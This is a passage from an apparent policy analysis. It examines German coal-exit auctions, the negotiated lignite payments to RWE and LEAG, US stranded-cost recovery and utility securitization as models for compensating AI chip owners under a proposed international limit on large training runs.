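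Nobody has shown how much of the money went to plants that would have closed anyway. The first round paid old, loss-making plants, which is good evidence that some of it did. But owners brought 4,166 MW of capacity back in 2022 and 2023, so those plants were worth running when prices were high, and some might have stayed open for years without the auctions.

Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen judge the auctions fairly positively. They estimate that replacing the coal power from the first five rounds with Germany's current mix of sources could save about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The rounds cost €700 million, or about €2.30 per tonne saved. That figure is too low if some of the plants would have closed anyway, but even if nine-tenths of the savings would have happened without the auctions, the cost would be €23 per tonne, far below the price of an EU emission permit in 2022. The savings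 also depend on Germany cancelling a matching number of permits, since other companies in the EU could otherwise use them.

Scott and colleagues are more cautious, calling the auctions effective but "not necessarily cost-effective". The first four rounds delivered 82% of the cut in coal capacity that Germany wanted between 2018 and 2022. But Germany had spare power plants, money to pay the owners, and a rising carbon price that made coal less valuable. Before the auctions began, Aurora expected them to cost about €1.2 billion by 2030 and still miss the coal plan's goals, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Planned coal exit auctions in Germany unlikely to achieve goals*. The auctions cost less than two-thirds of that and attracted 98% of the capacity the agency sought.

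### Small clusters of chips

An auction only works if some bids can fail, but consolidation would apply to every chip cluster above the threshold. No bid could fail, so every owner could ask for the maximum price. Germany could postpone this problem because it only needed part of its coal fleet to close in each round.

Chip owners could compete in a similar auction if the secure sites were short of space, which the MIRI draft expects at first. Suppose small owners hold 100,000 H100-equivalents and the sites have room for 60,000. The government could ask each registered owner for the price at which it would sell, buy the cheapest 40,000 and store them switched off. The other owners would move their chips to the sites and keep using them. Owners with idle chips would sell cheaply, while owners with paying users would ask for more or keep theirs. The government would learn from the bids how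 much owners value their chips, which it could not easily find out another way. Collusion would probably be difficult because the bidders would include many universities, start-ups and ordinary companies.

Bids should be in dollars per H100-equivalent, so that old and new chips compete on the same terms. Ranking bids by the chips' past use would repeat the Moorburg problem, because the government would buy the busiest chips and their users would move to the remaining ones.

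The price would depend heavily on when the auction took place. Before the restrictions, the laboratory with 64 H100s would want at least the $1.8 million it expected to earn, or about $28,000 per chip. Once the restrictions applied, it would accept anything above the $500,000 it could still earn legally, or about $8,000 per chip. The later auction would save the government a lot of money, but only because the laboratory had already lost $1.3 million without compensation. A low bid under such conditions is poor evidence that the owner was treated fairly.

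The first German round took three months from bids to results, so the 120 days in Article V would allow one round at that pace. Elsewhere, the draft allows two years for the smallest clusters, which would leave room for several rounds with a falling cap. Srivastav and Zaehringer also suggest "menu bids", in which an owner names a separate price for each possible closing date. A laboratory in the middle of a project might ask for $900,000 to hand over its chips within 30 days but only $600,000 if it could finish the project first.

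A falling cap would also help offset what owners could gain by waiting. Scott and colleagues point out that each coal plant that closes can make the remaining ones more valuable, because electricity becomes scarcer. The same could happen with chips, especially if the coalition also limited the production of new ones.

In an auction for chips, the lowest bids would come from owners of worn-out or outdated ones, just as coal plants already close to shutting down won the coal auctions. Paying for old chips would be less wasteful, because a closed coal plant stays closed, while someone could buy discarded chips and assemble them into a hidden cluster. As with compensation, the auction would need a cut-off date, or people would buy old hardware just to sell it to the government. Srivastav and Zaehringer worry less about this with coal, partly because Germany prohibits new coal plants.

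Auctions are a poor way to find unregistered clusters. An owner that bids reveals that it has chips, and if it loses, it isn't paid. Unregistered owners would be more likely to come forward if the government promised a fixed price to everyone who did. The government should therefore probably offer a fixed price first and hold an auction only for registered owners.

### A few very large owners

Germany held no auctions for its large lignite plants, because they were closely linked to neighbouring mines and because there were only two major owners, which "makes a truly competitive auction difficult", as the European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021) records.

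The owners of the largest AI data centers would have similar power over the price. Suppose four companies hold 5 million H100-equivalents and a government wants to buy 4 million. If the largest company holds 2 million, the other three can supply only 3 million, so the government needs at least 1 million from the largest. That company can therefore ask for the price cap on at least half of its chips. It could do this without colluding, as long as it knew roughly what the others own. In the first German round, two-thirds of the money went to RWE even though there were enough bids.

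Splitting the purchase into rounds would not help much, because the same few companies would take part in each round and learn how the others bid. Srivastav and Zaehringer recommend other incentives where ownership is concentrated. In Chile, for example, owners who scrapped coal plants could get loans to build renewable plants.

Under the MIRI draft, however, the owners of the largest data centers would keep their chips but all lose permission for large training runs at once. The government would therefore have no reason to hold an auction to find the owners who would accept the least compensation. If it decided to pay them, it would have to negotiate the amounts or set them by formula.

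## Negotiated payments to lignite operators and the test for overpayment

Germany negotiated payments of €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, the two main owners of its large lignite plants. No rival bids limited these sums, so the main check on overpayment was the European Commission, which had to approve them as state aid. Its review took three years for RWE and almost five for LEAG, and by the end LEAG was no longer guaranteed the full amount.

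### Why Germany did not hold an auction

Germany gave the European Commission two reasons for negotiating lignite closures instead of auctioning them. First, the links between plants and mines made an auction's result too uncertain to plan around. Lignite yields too little heat for its weight to be worth transporting far, and mine planners need years of notice when a plant closes. Second, competition would have been weak, because RWE and LEAG together controlled 90% of Germany's lignite capacity, and in the Rhineland RWE owned the mines and all the larger plants. The Commission accepted these reasons when it approved RWE's payment in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023).

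Some objectors wanted to create competition by putting small lignite plants into the same auction. Germany expected the roughly 45 small plants to offer only about 0.9 GW together, less than the capacity of one of RWE's newest units.

### The two agreements

| | RWE | LEAG |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Rhineland | Lusatia and Leipzig area, eastern Germany |
| Payment | €2.6 billion | Up to €1.75 billion |
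| Scheduled closures | Nine units from 2020 to January 2025, six from 2028 to March 2030, one in 2033 after four years on standby | Four units in 2028, two in 2029, one in 2035, four in 2038 |
| Instalments | €173 million a year for 2020–2023, €318 million a year for 2024–2029 | Fixed sums from 2025 to 2029, then variable sums until 2042 at the latest |
| EU approval | 11 December 2023 | 18 November 2025 |

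In the February 2021 contract, both companies gave up their right to challenge the closures or the payments in court. LEAG's owners signed waivers too. The owners' waivers mattered because LEAG's parent companies were foreign, and LEAG had cited the Energy Charter Treaty, which Vattenfall had used to take Germany to arbitration. Under the latest waiver, an owner that sues must repay the state's legal costs.

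In October 2022, during the energy crisis, RWE agreed with Germany to close its three newest units in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038, and in return two older units could run for 15 more months. The payment stayed the same. RWE may not have given up much, because the research institute Öko-Institut had already expected lignite to become less profitable from 2024 if carbon prices stayed high and gas prices settled down.

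### A price without a published formula

The government announced the sums long before it explained them. According to the think tank FÖS (2020), the draft coal law justified the payments as compensation for lost revenue at plants closing by the end of 2029, and said the companies would use the money mainly to restore their mines. The calculation was supposed to resemble an existing formula for paying lignite plants on standby. In a question published by the Bundestag, members of parliament complained that the government kept referring to a "formula-based" method without explaining it, and asked for the formula.

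The government's calculation of the compensation became public only after Greenpeace requested it from the economics ministry. Ember's *Germany's flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021) concluded that three of the government's assumptions had inflated the total. The full analysis, which Greenpeace published, found that changing any one of them would have roughly halved the total and changing all three would have reduced it to €343 million.

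Öko-Institut made a less drastic estimate in 2020. It proposed setting payments by a published rule that followed the electricity and carbon markets. According to FÖS (2020), this rule would have given RWE between €1.66 billion and €2.66 billion, depending on the cost of changing its mines, and LEAG about €0.77 billion. RWE's actual payment was near the top of its range, but LEAG's was more than twice the estimate. Öko-Institut's *Assessment of the planned compensation payments for decommissioning German lignite power plants* calls the rule generous, which makes the gap for LEAG harder to defend.

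### One plant-year at three sets of prices

The estimates differ so much because a lignite plant's profit is a small difference between large income and large costs. Its main income depends on the price of electricity, and its largest cost is often carbon dioxide permits.

The formula that Germany and LEAG agreed in 2025 can be used to show this. The Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025), an amendment to the 2021 contract, sets these costs for an older LEAG unit in its first year after closure:

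- €1.97 for each megawatt-hour of heat in the fuel
- €19.52 per megawatt-hour of electricity for the plant's avoidable fixed costs
- €11.28 per megawatt-hour of electricity for the mine's avoidable fixed costs

Jänschwalde C, a 465 MW unit, is due to close at the end of 2028. The example assumes that it turns 36% of the fuel's heat into electricity, emits 1.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and would have run at full power for 5,000 hours in 2029. Fuel would then cost €5.47 per megawatt-hour of electricity, and all costs other than carbon would come to about €36.30. The table applies the average market prices of three past years to 2029, ignoring inflation and minor costs and revenues.

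| Prices from | Electricity (€ per MWh) | Carbon (€ per tonne) | Carbon cost (€ per MWh) | Profit (€ per MWh) | Profit for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30.5 | 25 | 27.5 | −33.3 | None |
| 2021 | 96.8 | 53 | 58.3 | 2.2 | €5 million |
| 2022 | 235.4 | 81 | 89.1 | 110.0 | €256 million |

Closing the unit would cost LEAG nothing at 2020 prices, but a quarter of a billion euros in a single year at 2022 prices. A €10 increase in the carbon price alone would reduce the year's profit by about €26 million. The example is rough, since a real plant would avoid running in the cheapest hours, but no reasonable choice of operating hours would make the three results similar.

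### How the Commission tested RWE's payment

RWE argued that the €2.6 billion was not state aid, because it compensated the company for interference with its property and was less than its loss. The European Commission disagreed, concluding that German law would not have required any payment. Fourteen of RWE's 16 units would be fully written off by the time they closed. The other two had opened in 2012, when RWE should have known that climate policy might shorten their lives, and RWE had more than seven years' notice that they would close in 2030. The Commission cited a 2009 German ruling against a laying-hen farm operator who had been expecting to recover an investment over 15 to 20 years when animal welfare rules tightened. The court held that owners have no right to be protected from new laws for as long as it takes to recover their investment.

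The Commission also rejected the comparison with nuclear power, because lignite operators had no statutory promise like the 2002 electricity volumes.

Germany could still pay RWE more than the law required, as long as it did not overcompensate the company. Without an auction, the Commission tests for overcompensation by estimating the owner's forgone profit, which is the profit it could have expected without the closure order minus the profit it can expect with it. Extra costs may also count, but only if early closure directly causes them. The payment must not exceed the forgone profit plus these costs, with all amounts converted to present value so that money due later counts for less.

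Germany's first calculation did not convince the Commission. In March 2021, the Commission questioned Germany's assumption that plants would have run for up to 70 years. Germany claimed lost profits as far ahead as 2061. It had also used energy price projections from 2018, left out the mines' fixed costs, and supplied separate figures for only two units.

In December 2022 Germany submitted a new calculation that covered a much shorter period, ending in December 2026. It counted forgone profits only from eight units that had closed or would close by March 2025. For units that had already closed, it used futures prices for electricity and carbon permits from shortly before each closure. For most of the others, it used futures prices from October and November 2022. It now included the mines' fixed costs. The forgone profits had a present value of €2.2 billion, compared with €1.7 billion for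 the payment, so the Commission approved the payment.

The result is fairly robust to changes in the data. Three of the units had not yet closed, and their profits depended on prices from the energy crisis. The Commission let Germany use those prices because RWE could have sold the electricity in advance at that level. Without these units, the total would fall by €479 million to about €1.7 billion, roughly the value of the payment. Germany also claimed nothing for the seven units closing after 2026.

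But without discounting, RWE's compensation of €2.6 billion exceeds its forgone profits of €2.3 billion. The payment passed the overpayment test partly because RWE receives the money over a longer period than it would have earned the profits, and because the Commission accepted a discount rate of 7.5%.

Timing matters even more, because Germany agreed on the sum when electricity was cheap and later justified it with prices that nobody had expected. RWE was not necessarily overpaid in the end, since it gave up plants that had become very profitable. But the test could show only that the payment was below RWE's loss as measured later, not that Germany had bargained well in 2020 or that RWE would have refused a lower offer.

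### LEAG's adjustable payment

LEAG could not use the same short calculation because its plants close between 2028 and 2038. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a plant closes more than three years after the aid is awarded, the government normally has to update the payment using recent data. For RWE, Germany avoided this by claiming profits only for units that closed sooner.

Germany and LEAG therefore split the €1.75 billion into a fixed part of about €1.2 billion and a variable part of up to €550 million that depends on forgone profits, according to Particle.news' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag*. The fixed part covers the extra costs of closing early, including payments to workers, additional costs after mining ends, and lost interest on money set aside for the mines, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support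 LEAG*. The fixed part alone is more than Öko-Institut's estimate for the whole payment, though the two figures may not cover the same costs.

The Commission indicated in June 2024 that it could accept such an arrangement. Parliament approved the necessary contract changes on 6 November 2025 (Leuschner, 2025, *November 2025*), and the Commission gave final approval twelve days later.

For each power unit, the variable part works as follows:

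1. LEAG can claim for up to five years after the unit's legal closing date, but for no year after 2042.
2. By 30 June of each year, LEAG reports its data to the Bundesnetzagentur, which may investigate and call in outside experts.
3. The agency works out what the unit would have earned that year, using the previous year's average prices for electricity and carbon permits to be delivered in the year in question.
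4. If the result is zero or negative two years in a row, the claims for that unit end.

A separate formula covers LEAG's briquette and lignite dust business. Total payments cannot exceed €1.75 billion, and a yearly limit applies until 2039. If prices returned to their 2022 level, two plant-years like the one above would use up almost all of the €550 million. LEAG therefore bears the risk of low prices and gains little from very high ones.

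LEAG loses the variable payment for any unit it closes before the legal closure date, unless the government moved that date forward. In a bad market, this hardly matters because the payment would probably be zero anyway. But if LEAG expects prices to recover, the rule gives it a perverse incentive to keep a weak plant open.

The formula also doesn't subtract what LEAG earns from reusing the old sites. In 2026 LEAG won seven contracts for gas plants that can switch to hydrogen, six of them planned at Jänschwalde and Boxberg, according to Lausitzer Rundschau's *Leag in Cottbus*. When a similar question came up for RWE, the Commission replied that companies would have to compete for any support for new plants, and that the support would cover different costs. That is reasonable for the subsidy, but an existing site with a grid connection still has value for its owner.

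### Was bargaining worth it?

Bargaining did get plants closed. RWE shut its first unit within five months of the law's adoption. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) reports that the company had closed five units and stopped making briquettes by the time the Commission approved the payment. RWE had received nothing until then, because the contract made payment depend on approval. Negotiation also let the government plan the closures around the mines and the roughly 7,500 lignite jobs at RWE's power subsidiary, and it made the 2022 exchange of closing dates much easier.

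The companies' waivers are worth less if the Commission was right that they had no claim to compensation. However, Germany would have had to win that argument in court, and it had already been through a decade of litigation over its nuclear exit. A government might sensibly pay something to avoid another lawsuit even if it expected to win.

The case against the deals is strongest for LEAG. Germany promised the company a fixed sum for profits many years in the future without showing how it calculated the sum, and independent analysts found it far too high. *Entschädigungen für Kraftwerksstilllegungen nach KVBG*, Ziehm's legal opinion for ClientEarth, also describes the payments as state help with mining duties the operators already had. For RWE, the Commission answered that the approved calculation contained no mine restoration costs. The objection is harder to dismiss for LEAG because the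 fixed part of its compensation includes such costs, though only those due to early closure.

Germany could have had most of the benefits of negotiation without the secrecy. Closing dates, waivers and a published formula can all go into one contract, as LEAG's revised agreement shows.

### A handful of large chip owners

A government negotiating with the owners of the largest AI data centers, who could afford long lawsuits, might pay them to waive their claims or to cooperate with inspectors who want to see training code.

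Other countries in the coalition would want to know that such a payment was not a hidden subsidy. RWE's competitors worried that it would use its compensation to expand into renewable energy. An AI company could similarly use an excessive payment to undercut foreign rivals when selling access to existing models. The Commission's test would be a useful starting point, but forgone profit would be much harder to measure for chips.

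After a lignite plant closes, electricity and carbon permits still have market prices, so the Bundesnetzagentur can calculate what the plant would have earned. Once large training runs are illegal, nobody can observe what companies would have paid for them, so a regulator could measure only what the chips earn from the uses that remain legal.

The other side of the comparison would have to be an estimate fixed in advance. Before the agreement, the laboratory with 64 H100s expected to earn about $1.07 per H100-hour after running costs. If a government used this figure for a cluster of 100,000 H100s running all year, and legal uses brought in $0.30 per hour, as in the laboratory's case, it would put the owner's loss for the year at about $675 million. If demand for existing AI services raised earnings to $0.80, the loss would fall to about $237 million, and at $1.07 there would be no loss.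 Adjusting the payment each year would save the government a lot of money if chips became scarce and rental prices rose.

The reference figure would soon have to fall below $1.07, because chips lose value as they age and better ones appear. The contract would need a schedule for reducing the figure and a final year, as LEAG's has. It would also need to account for how much an owner actually uses its chips, its electricity costs, and any savings from not buying the next generation. For a company that trains its own models, even the starting figure would be uncertain, because the company profits from selling the models and may never have rented out a chip.

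The agreement would also change the prices the regulator observes. Germany allowed for a similar effect in RWE's case by assuming electricity would have been 1.7% to 3.2% cheaper if the plants had stayed open. The correction for chips could be far larger, because the rules would affect every large cluster at once. Chips barred from training would become available to run existing models, which would lower rental prices, while a limit on new production would raise them.

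A few large owners could also influence the index by renting capacity to one another at artificially low prices, which would make each appear to have lost more. LEAG's formula excludes profit margins on supplies within the company when calculating certain costs. A chip formula would need a stricter rule that counts only rentals between unrelated companies and gives inspectors access to the contracts.

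## Stranded cost recovery in US electricity restructuring

RWE and LEAG sold their electricity in a competitive market, and no regulator had promised them a price for it. Most American utilities in the mid-1990s had more assurance, because each was the only seller in its territory and a state commission set its prices high enough to repay what it had spent. When states began to let customers choose their supplier, the utilities asked for compensation for plants they had built under the old rules, and most states planned to pay them in full.

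### How customers' bills repaid a power plant

A commission set rates to cover a utility's operating costs, repay its investments over time, and provide a return on the part not yet repaid. In exchange for its monopoly, the utility had to serve everyone in its territory and build enough capacity to meet future demand.

*The FERC, Stranded Cost Recovery, and Municipalization* (Basheda, Chodorow and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a $50 million plant that produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year for ten years. If the commission allows a return of 8%, customers pay $5 million of the investment and a $4 million return in the first year, or $90 per megawatt-hour before fuel. By the tenth year, the return has fallen to $400,000 and the charge to $54. If the state opens the market on the day the plant is finished, and competitive sales will repay only $40 million in present value, the stranded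 cost is $10 million.

Regulated electricity prices followed average costs, while competitive prices follow the cost of producing one more unit. Borenstein and Bushnell (2015), in *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*, explain that the two were unusually far apart in the 1990s. Utilities had built more capacity than they needed, which raised the average cost, while cheap natural gas kept wholesale prices low. Large industrial customers wanted to buy at the wholesale price, but much of their saving would have come from shifting the cost of the old plants to someone else.

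Generating plants made up only about a third of the expected losses, according to *Electric Utilities* (Cohen 1998), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office. Long-term contracts made up another third. Many of these resulted from the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA), a 1978 federal law that required utilities to buy power from certain small producers. Some states had set the contract prices assuming that oil might reach $100 a barrel, but it averaged less than $15 in 1998. Most of the remaining losses were "regulatory assets", costs that a commission had told a utility to collect from customers later.

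Estimates of the national total ranged from $10 billion to $500 billion, though most fell between $100 billion and $200 billion. Cohen compares three. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated $72 billion to $104 billion after tax, the consultancy Resource Data International $122 billion, and the credit rating agency Moody's $136 billion. Estimates depended heavily on whether they subtracted the extra value of plants that would earn more under competition. Before that subtraction, Resource Data International's figure was $202 billion, including $86 billion for nuclear plants, as its analysts explained in Public Utilities Fortnightly, a trade magazine. In Texas alone, a draft by the commission's staff gave a range from a $22 billion loss to a $2.9 billion gain, according to *Stranded Costs Projected at -$2.9B to $22B* in the same magazine.

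### The formula in Order 888

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales, for instance from a large utility to a town that runs its own local grid. In April 1996, its Order 888 required utilities to carry competitors' power over their transmission lines. The town could now buy elsewhere, and its old supplier might be left with the costs of plants it had built partly for the town. FERC (1996) allowed the supplier to seek recovery of "legitimate, prudent and verifiable" stranded costs from the departing customer, so that the remaining customers would not have to pay them.

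The rule, as codified in eCFR's *Recovery of stranded costs by public utilities and transmitting utilities*, limits who can claim:

- The utility must show that it spent the money in the reasonable expectation of continuing to serve that customer.
- If the contract had a notice clause, FERC presumes that this expectation ended with the notice period, unless the utility proves otherwise.
- For contracts signed after 11 July 1994, the utility can recover only what the contract itself provides for, such as an exit fee.

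The amount comes from a formula:

Stranded cost = (expected yearly revenue − market value of the freed power per year) × years the utility could have expected to serve the customer

Expected revenue is normally the customer's average annual payment over the previous three years, minus the part for transmission. Suppose a town paid $10 million a year excluding transmission, the utility can resell the power for $7 million a year, and it could have expected to keep the town for another four years. The town owes $12 million before discounting. If the town thinks the utility has underestimated the resale value, it may market the power itself. Finding a buyer at $8 million a year would reduce the total it owes to $8 million before discounting.

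The formula's weakness is that it holds revenue constant, although the cost of a fixed set of plants falls as customers pay it off. Basheda and colleagues imagine a customer whose share of plant costs starts at $100 a year and falls by $10 each year, while the market value of the power stays at $10. The true stranded cost over ten years is $450. What the formula gives depends on the number of years FERC chooses:

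| Expected years of service | Formula | True stranded cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $270 | $450 |
| 5 | $450 | $450 |
| 7 | $630 | $450 |
| 10 | $900 | $450 |

Basheda and colleagues had worked for El Paso Electric in a dispute with the city of Las Cruces, New Mexico, over this kind of payment, and a utility has an interest in a longer period. But their arithmetic is right, and it shows that the formula can produce overpayments as easily as underpayments. They propose choosing the number of years that gives the same answer as a more accurate method. That would work, but it makes the formula redundant, because the more accurate method has to be used first.

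FERC knew its estimate would be rough, but it refused to recalculate payments later because it thought certainty for both sides mattered more than precision and repeated recalculation would lead to repeated disputes. When it revised the order in 1997, FERC explained that it had also considered valuing each plant separately but rejected this as too complicated and costly.

### California's competition transition charge

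States decided how to recover stranded costs from retail customers. Some used a simple surcharge, such as Rhode Island's, which began at 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Michigan charged customers who left their utility. California, which opened its market at the end of March 1998, let the surcharge vary with the wholesale price.

The state cut rates for households and small businesses by 10%, financed the cut with bonds, and then capped the reduced rates. The utility subtracted the wholesale price of electricity, the cost of delivery and billing, and the bond payments from the capped rate. The remainder was the competition transition charge, which went toward the utility's stranded costs. Customers could not avoid the charge by switching suppliers.

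Suppose the capped rate is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, delivery and billing cost 4 cents, and the bonds cost 1 cent. If the wholesale price is 3 cents, the utility collects 2 cents toward its old investments. At 5 cents it collects nothing. This design made some sense because a high wholesale price also makes the old plants more valuable. But if the wholesale price rises to 15 cents, the utility loses 10 cents on every kilowatt-hour it has to buy.

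Wholesale prices soared in summer 2000 and stayed very high until May 2001, but California's two largest utilities could not raise their retail rates to match. The state had also required utilities to sell their fossil-fuel plants, and hardly anyone had bought power in advance at fixed prices. Pacific Gas & Electric went bankrupt and Southern California Edison came close. Borenstein and Bushnell attribute the crisis to the stranded cost recovery scheme, along with a real shortage of power and generators' ability to push up prices.

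### Did the state owe the utilities anything?

In *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract* (1996), Sidak and Spulber argued that regulation was a bargain in which utilities and their investors accepted burdens, such as the duty to serve everyone, in exchange for a regulated return. On this view, a state that ended the monopoly before investors got their money back broke the bargain and owed them the rest. The economist William Baumol, who had written a book on stranded costs with Sidak, took a similar view. Sidak and Spulber also argued that refusing to pay would be an unconstitutional taking.

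The first difficulty is whether the bargain existed. In a 1997 reply to critics, Sidak and Spulber relied on *Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court case about federal regulators' promises to savings banks. But those banks had agreements with the government about particular transactions, whereas utilities mostly had to infer a contract from statutes and decades of regulatory practice. The Cato Institute's *Stranded Investments, Stranded Intellectuals* objects that the statutes look more like ordinary favours to an interest group. Even if there was a bargain, it never guaranteed full recovery, because commissions could refuse to let a utility recover imprudent spending. FERC described the traditional principle as a "reasonable opportunity" to recover prudent costs.

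In *Stranded Costs, Takings, and the Law and Economics of Implicit Contracts*, Brennan and Boyd ask what terms on competition such a contract would have included if written down, and who could have adapted to competition at the lowest cost. The answer changes over time, because a utility in the 1970s could hardly have planned for the end of its monopoly, but by the mid-1990s it could ask a new wholesale customer for an exit fee. FERC's July 1994 cut-off fits this reasoning well.

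Opponents also said that investors had already been paid for the risk. Suppose a $100 million plant has a 2% chance each year of losing $40 million of its value to a change in the rules. Investors would want an extra $800,000 a year to accept this risk. If regulators had included that premium in the utility's allowed return, compensating investors for the loss would pay them twice. However, regulators set one overall return, so it is hard to tell whether it included this premium. Shares in the largest utilities in California, Pennsylvania and New England fell sharply in the mid-1990s, so investors had not fully expected the loss. They could still have been paid for the risk, just as an insurer collects premiums and still loses money when a house burns down.

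The Clinton administration had a better argument for payment. Regulation had stopped utilities from earning unusually high returns, so it seemed unfair to expose them to unusually low ones.

Critics including Crews (1995) object that recovery rewards poor choices. In *FERC Should Not Assist Stranded Cost Recovery*, comments by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes most regulation, he points out that companies in other industries never recover such losses. For plants already standing, the objection is more about fairness than efficiency, since a payment cannot change a decision made 20 years earlier. Cohen acknowledges that FERC's formula compensates utilities for past inefficiency, but finds that this leaves their incentive to control costs intact. However, companies may expect the same treatment next time and take less care.

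The objection also has little force where the utility had no choice. Regulators had required many of the PURPA contracts and had told utilities to postpone collecting the costs recorded as regulatory assets. The Cato article says regulators also compelled utilities to build plants that did not burn fossil fuels, often nuclear ones, but Cohen thinks utilities had more discretion over nuclear plants and so a weaker claim to recovery. The strongest claims therefore covered perhaps up to two-thirds of the total, and full recovery was more generous than the bargain argument can easily support.

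Supporters of recovery also warned that investors would demand higher returns in future if states broke their word. Investors soon funded plants without a guaranteed return, and independent producers' share of American electricity rose from 1.6% in 1997 to 25% in 2002. But most states had by then promised the utilities full recovery, so this does not show what investors would have done if the states had refused.

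### What the plants sold for

A state that made utilities sell their plants could calculate stranded costs by subtracting the sale price from the book value, without forecasting the plants' value. A sale also dealt with a conflict of interest, because a utility that kept its plants would receive a larger transition charge if it persuaded the commission that they were worth little. *Using Auctions to Divest Generation Assets* (1997) reports that regulators and customers were scrutinizing utilities' estimates for this reason.

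Despite the talk of stranded plants, the first large sale brought in well over book value. In August 1997 New England Electric System sold its non-nuclear generating business, including 18 power plants, for $1.59 billion, compared with a book value of $1.1 billion, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The New England Auction* (1998). On these figures, the sale had a negative stranded cost, a gain of $490 million that could offset losses elsewhere. Public Utilities Fortnightly (1998) reported that every sale announced by September 1998 had brought in at least book value.

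These sales do not show that stranded costs were imaginary. The New England sale left out nuclear plants, which accounted for the largest part of the expected losses, and California required utilities to sell only their fossil-fuel plants. Old plants also had low book values because customers had already paid for most of them, so a price of twice the book value could still be a modest sum. Some buyers may have paid too much, a possibility that *Did Power Plant Buyers Pay Too Much?* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1999) examined. If they did, the buyers bore the loss, since the seller already had the money and a regulator could safely deduct it from the charge.

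Some states used plant sale prices to correct what customers paid for stranded costs. Rhode Island planned to recalculate its 2.8-cent charge after the utilities auctioned their plants, and California would wait until after its auctions to set the total that utilities could recover. San Diego Gas & Electric paid off its stranded costs and cut its basic rates two and a half years early, mainly because its plants sold for more than book value, according to NCPA, a think tank that favours free markets.

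Corrections based on sales in the late 1990s could not account for the later rise in natural gas prices, which nearly tripled in the first half of the 2000s. Because gas plants usually set the market price of electricity, many of the nuclear and coal plants that had counted as stranded were extremely profitable by 2007. Customers had helped pay for these plants' expected losses and were now paying high market prices for their output. Illinois, Maryland and Maine began proceedings that people described as rolling back deregulation, but the pressure eased after 2009, when gas prices fell.

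A state could have avoided this by comparing regulated and market prices every year, much as Germany later agreed to do for LEAG. But this would have prolonged regulation and might have made owners less willing to take risks to improve their plants. If only operating plants qualified, it could also have kept uneconomic ones open.

### Chip owners without a regulated return

No commission approved the purchase of AI chips or limited what their owners could earn. The owners had no duty to serve anyone, and customers could go elsewhere. The regulatory bargain therefore gives the owners no general claim to recover what they spent. The Clinton administration's argument does not support such a claim either, because the owners could have kept all the profits if their investments had gone well.

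Some narrower claims would still hold. If a government ordered a company to buy chips, the company would be in much the same position as a utility with a PURPA contract. A written promise to cover certain costs later would resemble a regulatory asset. Encouragement would be a weaker basis for a claim. A company that received a grant to build a cluster for a public research programme could reasonably seek to recover the money of its own that it added because of the grant. A company that merely heard ministers praise investment in AI would have no such claim, because it could have decided differently.

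FERC's conditions would help to limit these claims. Suppose a defence ministry signs a five-year contract for computing at $10 million a year and may cancel with a year's notice. The supplier buys a cluster for the work, and after two years an international agreement forbids it. The supplier can still earn $4 million a year from other uses of the chips. It would lose $18 million over the remaining three years, but under FERC's presumption it could expect only one more year of revenue, so its claim would be $6 million. With a cut-off date, the parties to later contracts would have to specify who bears the loss.

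FERC's formula would suit chips poorly because they lose value so quickly. Suppose the laboratory with 64 H100s earned $1.2 million after running costs in the last year before the agreement, and expected $900,000, $600,000 and $300,000 in the next three. The expected income totals the $1.8 million assumed earlier, and the legal uses would still bring in $500,000, so the loss is $1.3 million. If the government instead used the last year's income for all three years, as FERC's approach would suggest, it would calculate a loss of $3.1 million.

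Chips are easier to value than power plants. Every plant has its own site, fuel supply and grid connection, so regulators had to hold an auction to learn what it was worth. One H100 is much like another, and a government could look up the price of used ones from before the agreement became likely. Suppose that price was $15,000. The laboratory's chips would then have been worth $960,000, although their book value was $1.2 million. The $240,000 difference would have been lost because better chips had come out, not because of the agreement to consolidate chips. FERC's rule similarly covers only costs stranded by the customer's new access to other suppliers.

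The resale price would also help test claims for lost profit. If the laboratory could have replaced its chips for $960,000 but expected to earn $1.8 million from them, much of the difference must have come from something other than the chips, such as its software, its customers or cheap electricity. A government might still decide to pay for that, but it should ask for separate evidence.

Resale prices after the agreement would be less reliable, because the agreement would affect them. If the price fell to $6,000, the laboratory's chips would have lost $576,000 in value. But a cap on new production could later raise the price, as higher gas prices raised the value of the nuclear plants. The government could pay the $576,000 on condition that the laboratory shares later gains. If the laboratory then sold its chips for $12,000 each, it would have $384,000 more than the government had assumed,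 and could return some or all of it.

Chip owners have no captive customers to bill for compensation, so a government could instead charge every registered cluster for the computing it sells. If 5 million H100-equivalents ran all year, a charge of 10 cents an hour on each would raise about $4.4 billion. Users of existing AI services would pay most of it if owners could pass it on, and some would look for cheaper computing in countries outside the agreement. A fixed charge would at least avoid California's mistake of making compensation depend on the money left over under a price cap.

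## Bonds repaid by customers for retired coal plants

California financed its 10% rate cut with bonds that customers repaid through a charge on their electricity bills. Utilities still use this method, known as securitization, and a few have applied it to coal plants that closed before customers had finished paying for them. Between 1997 and mid-2025, American utilities completed 108 securitizations worth $87.4 billion, according to *Utility Recovery Bond (URB) Market Update* (2025), a presentation by the financial adviser Saber Partners. Forty-one covered stranded costs, 35 covered storm damage, and only seven, worth $2.2 billion, were for retired coal plants.

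### From a state law to a line on the bill

The details vary by state, but the steps are much the same as in the order that the Michigan Public Service Commission (2020) issued for two coal units, Karn 1 and 2:

1. The legislature passes a law that allows such bonds. Michigan's law requires the bonds to cost customers less, in present value, than the usual way of repaying the plant. The state also promises investors that it will not reduce the charge later.
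2. The utility applies to the state commission, which issues a financing order. The order sets the maximum amount and the method for calculating the charge, and later commissions cannot revoke it.
3. The utility creates a separate company and sells it the right to collect the charge. If the utility goes bankrupt, its creditors have no claim on that right.
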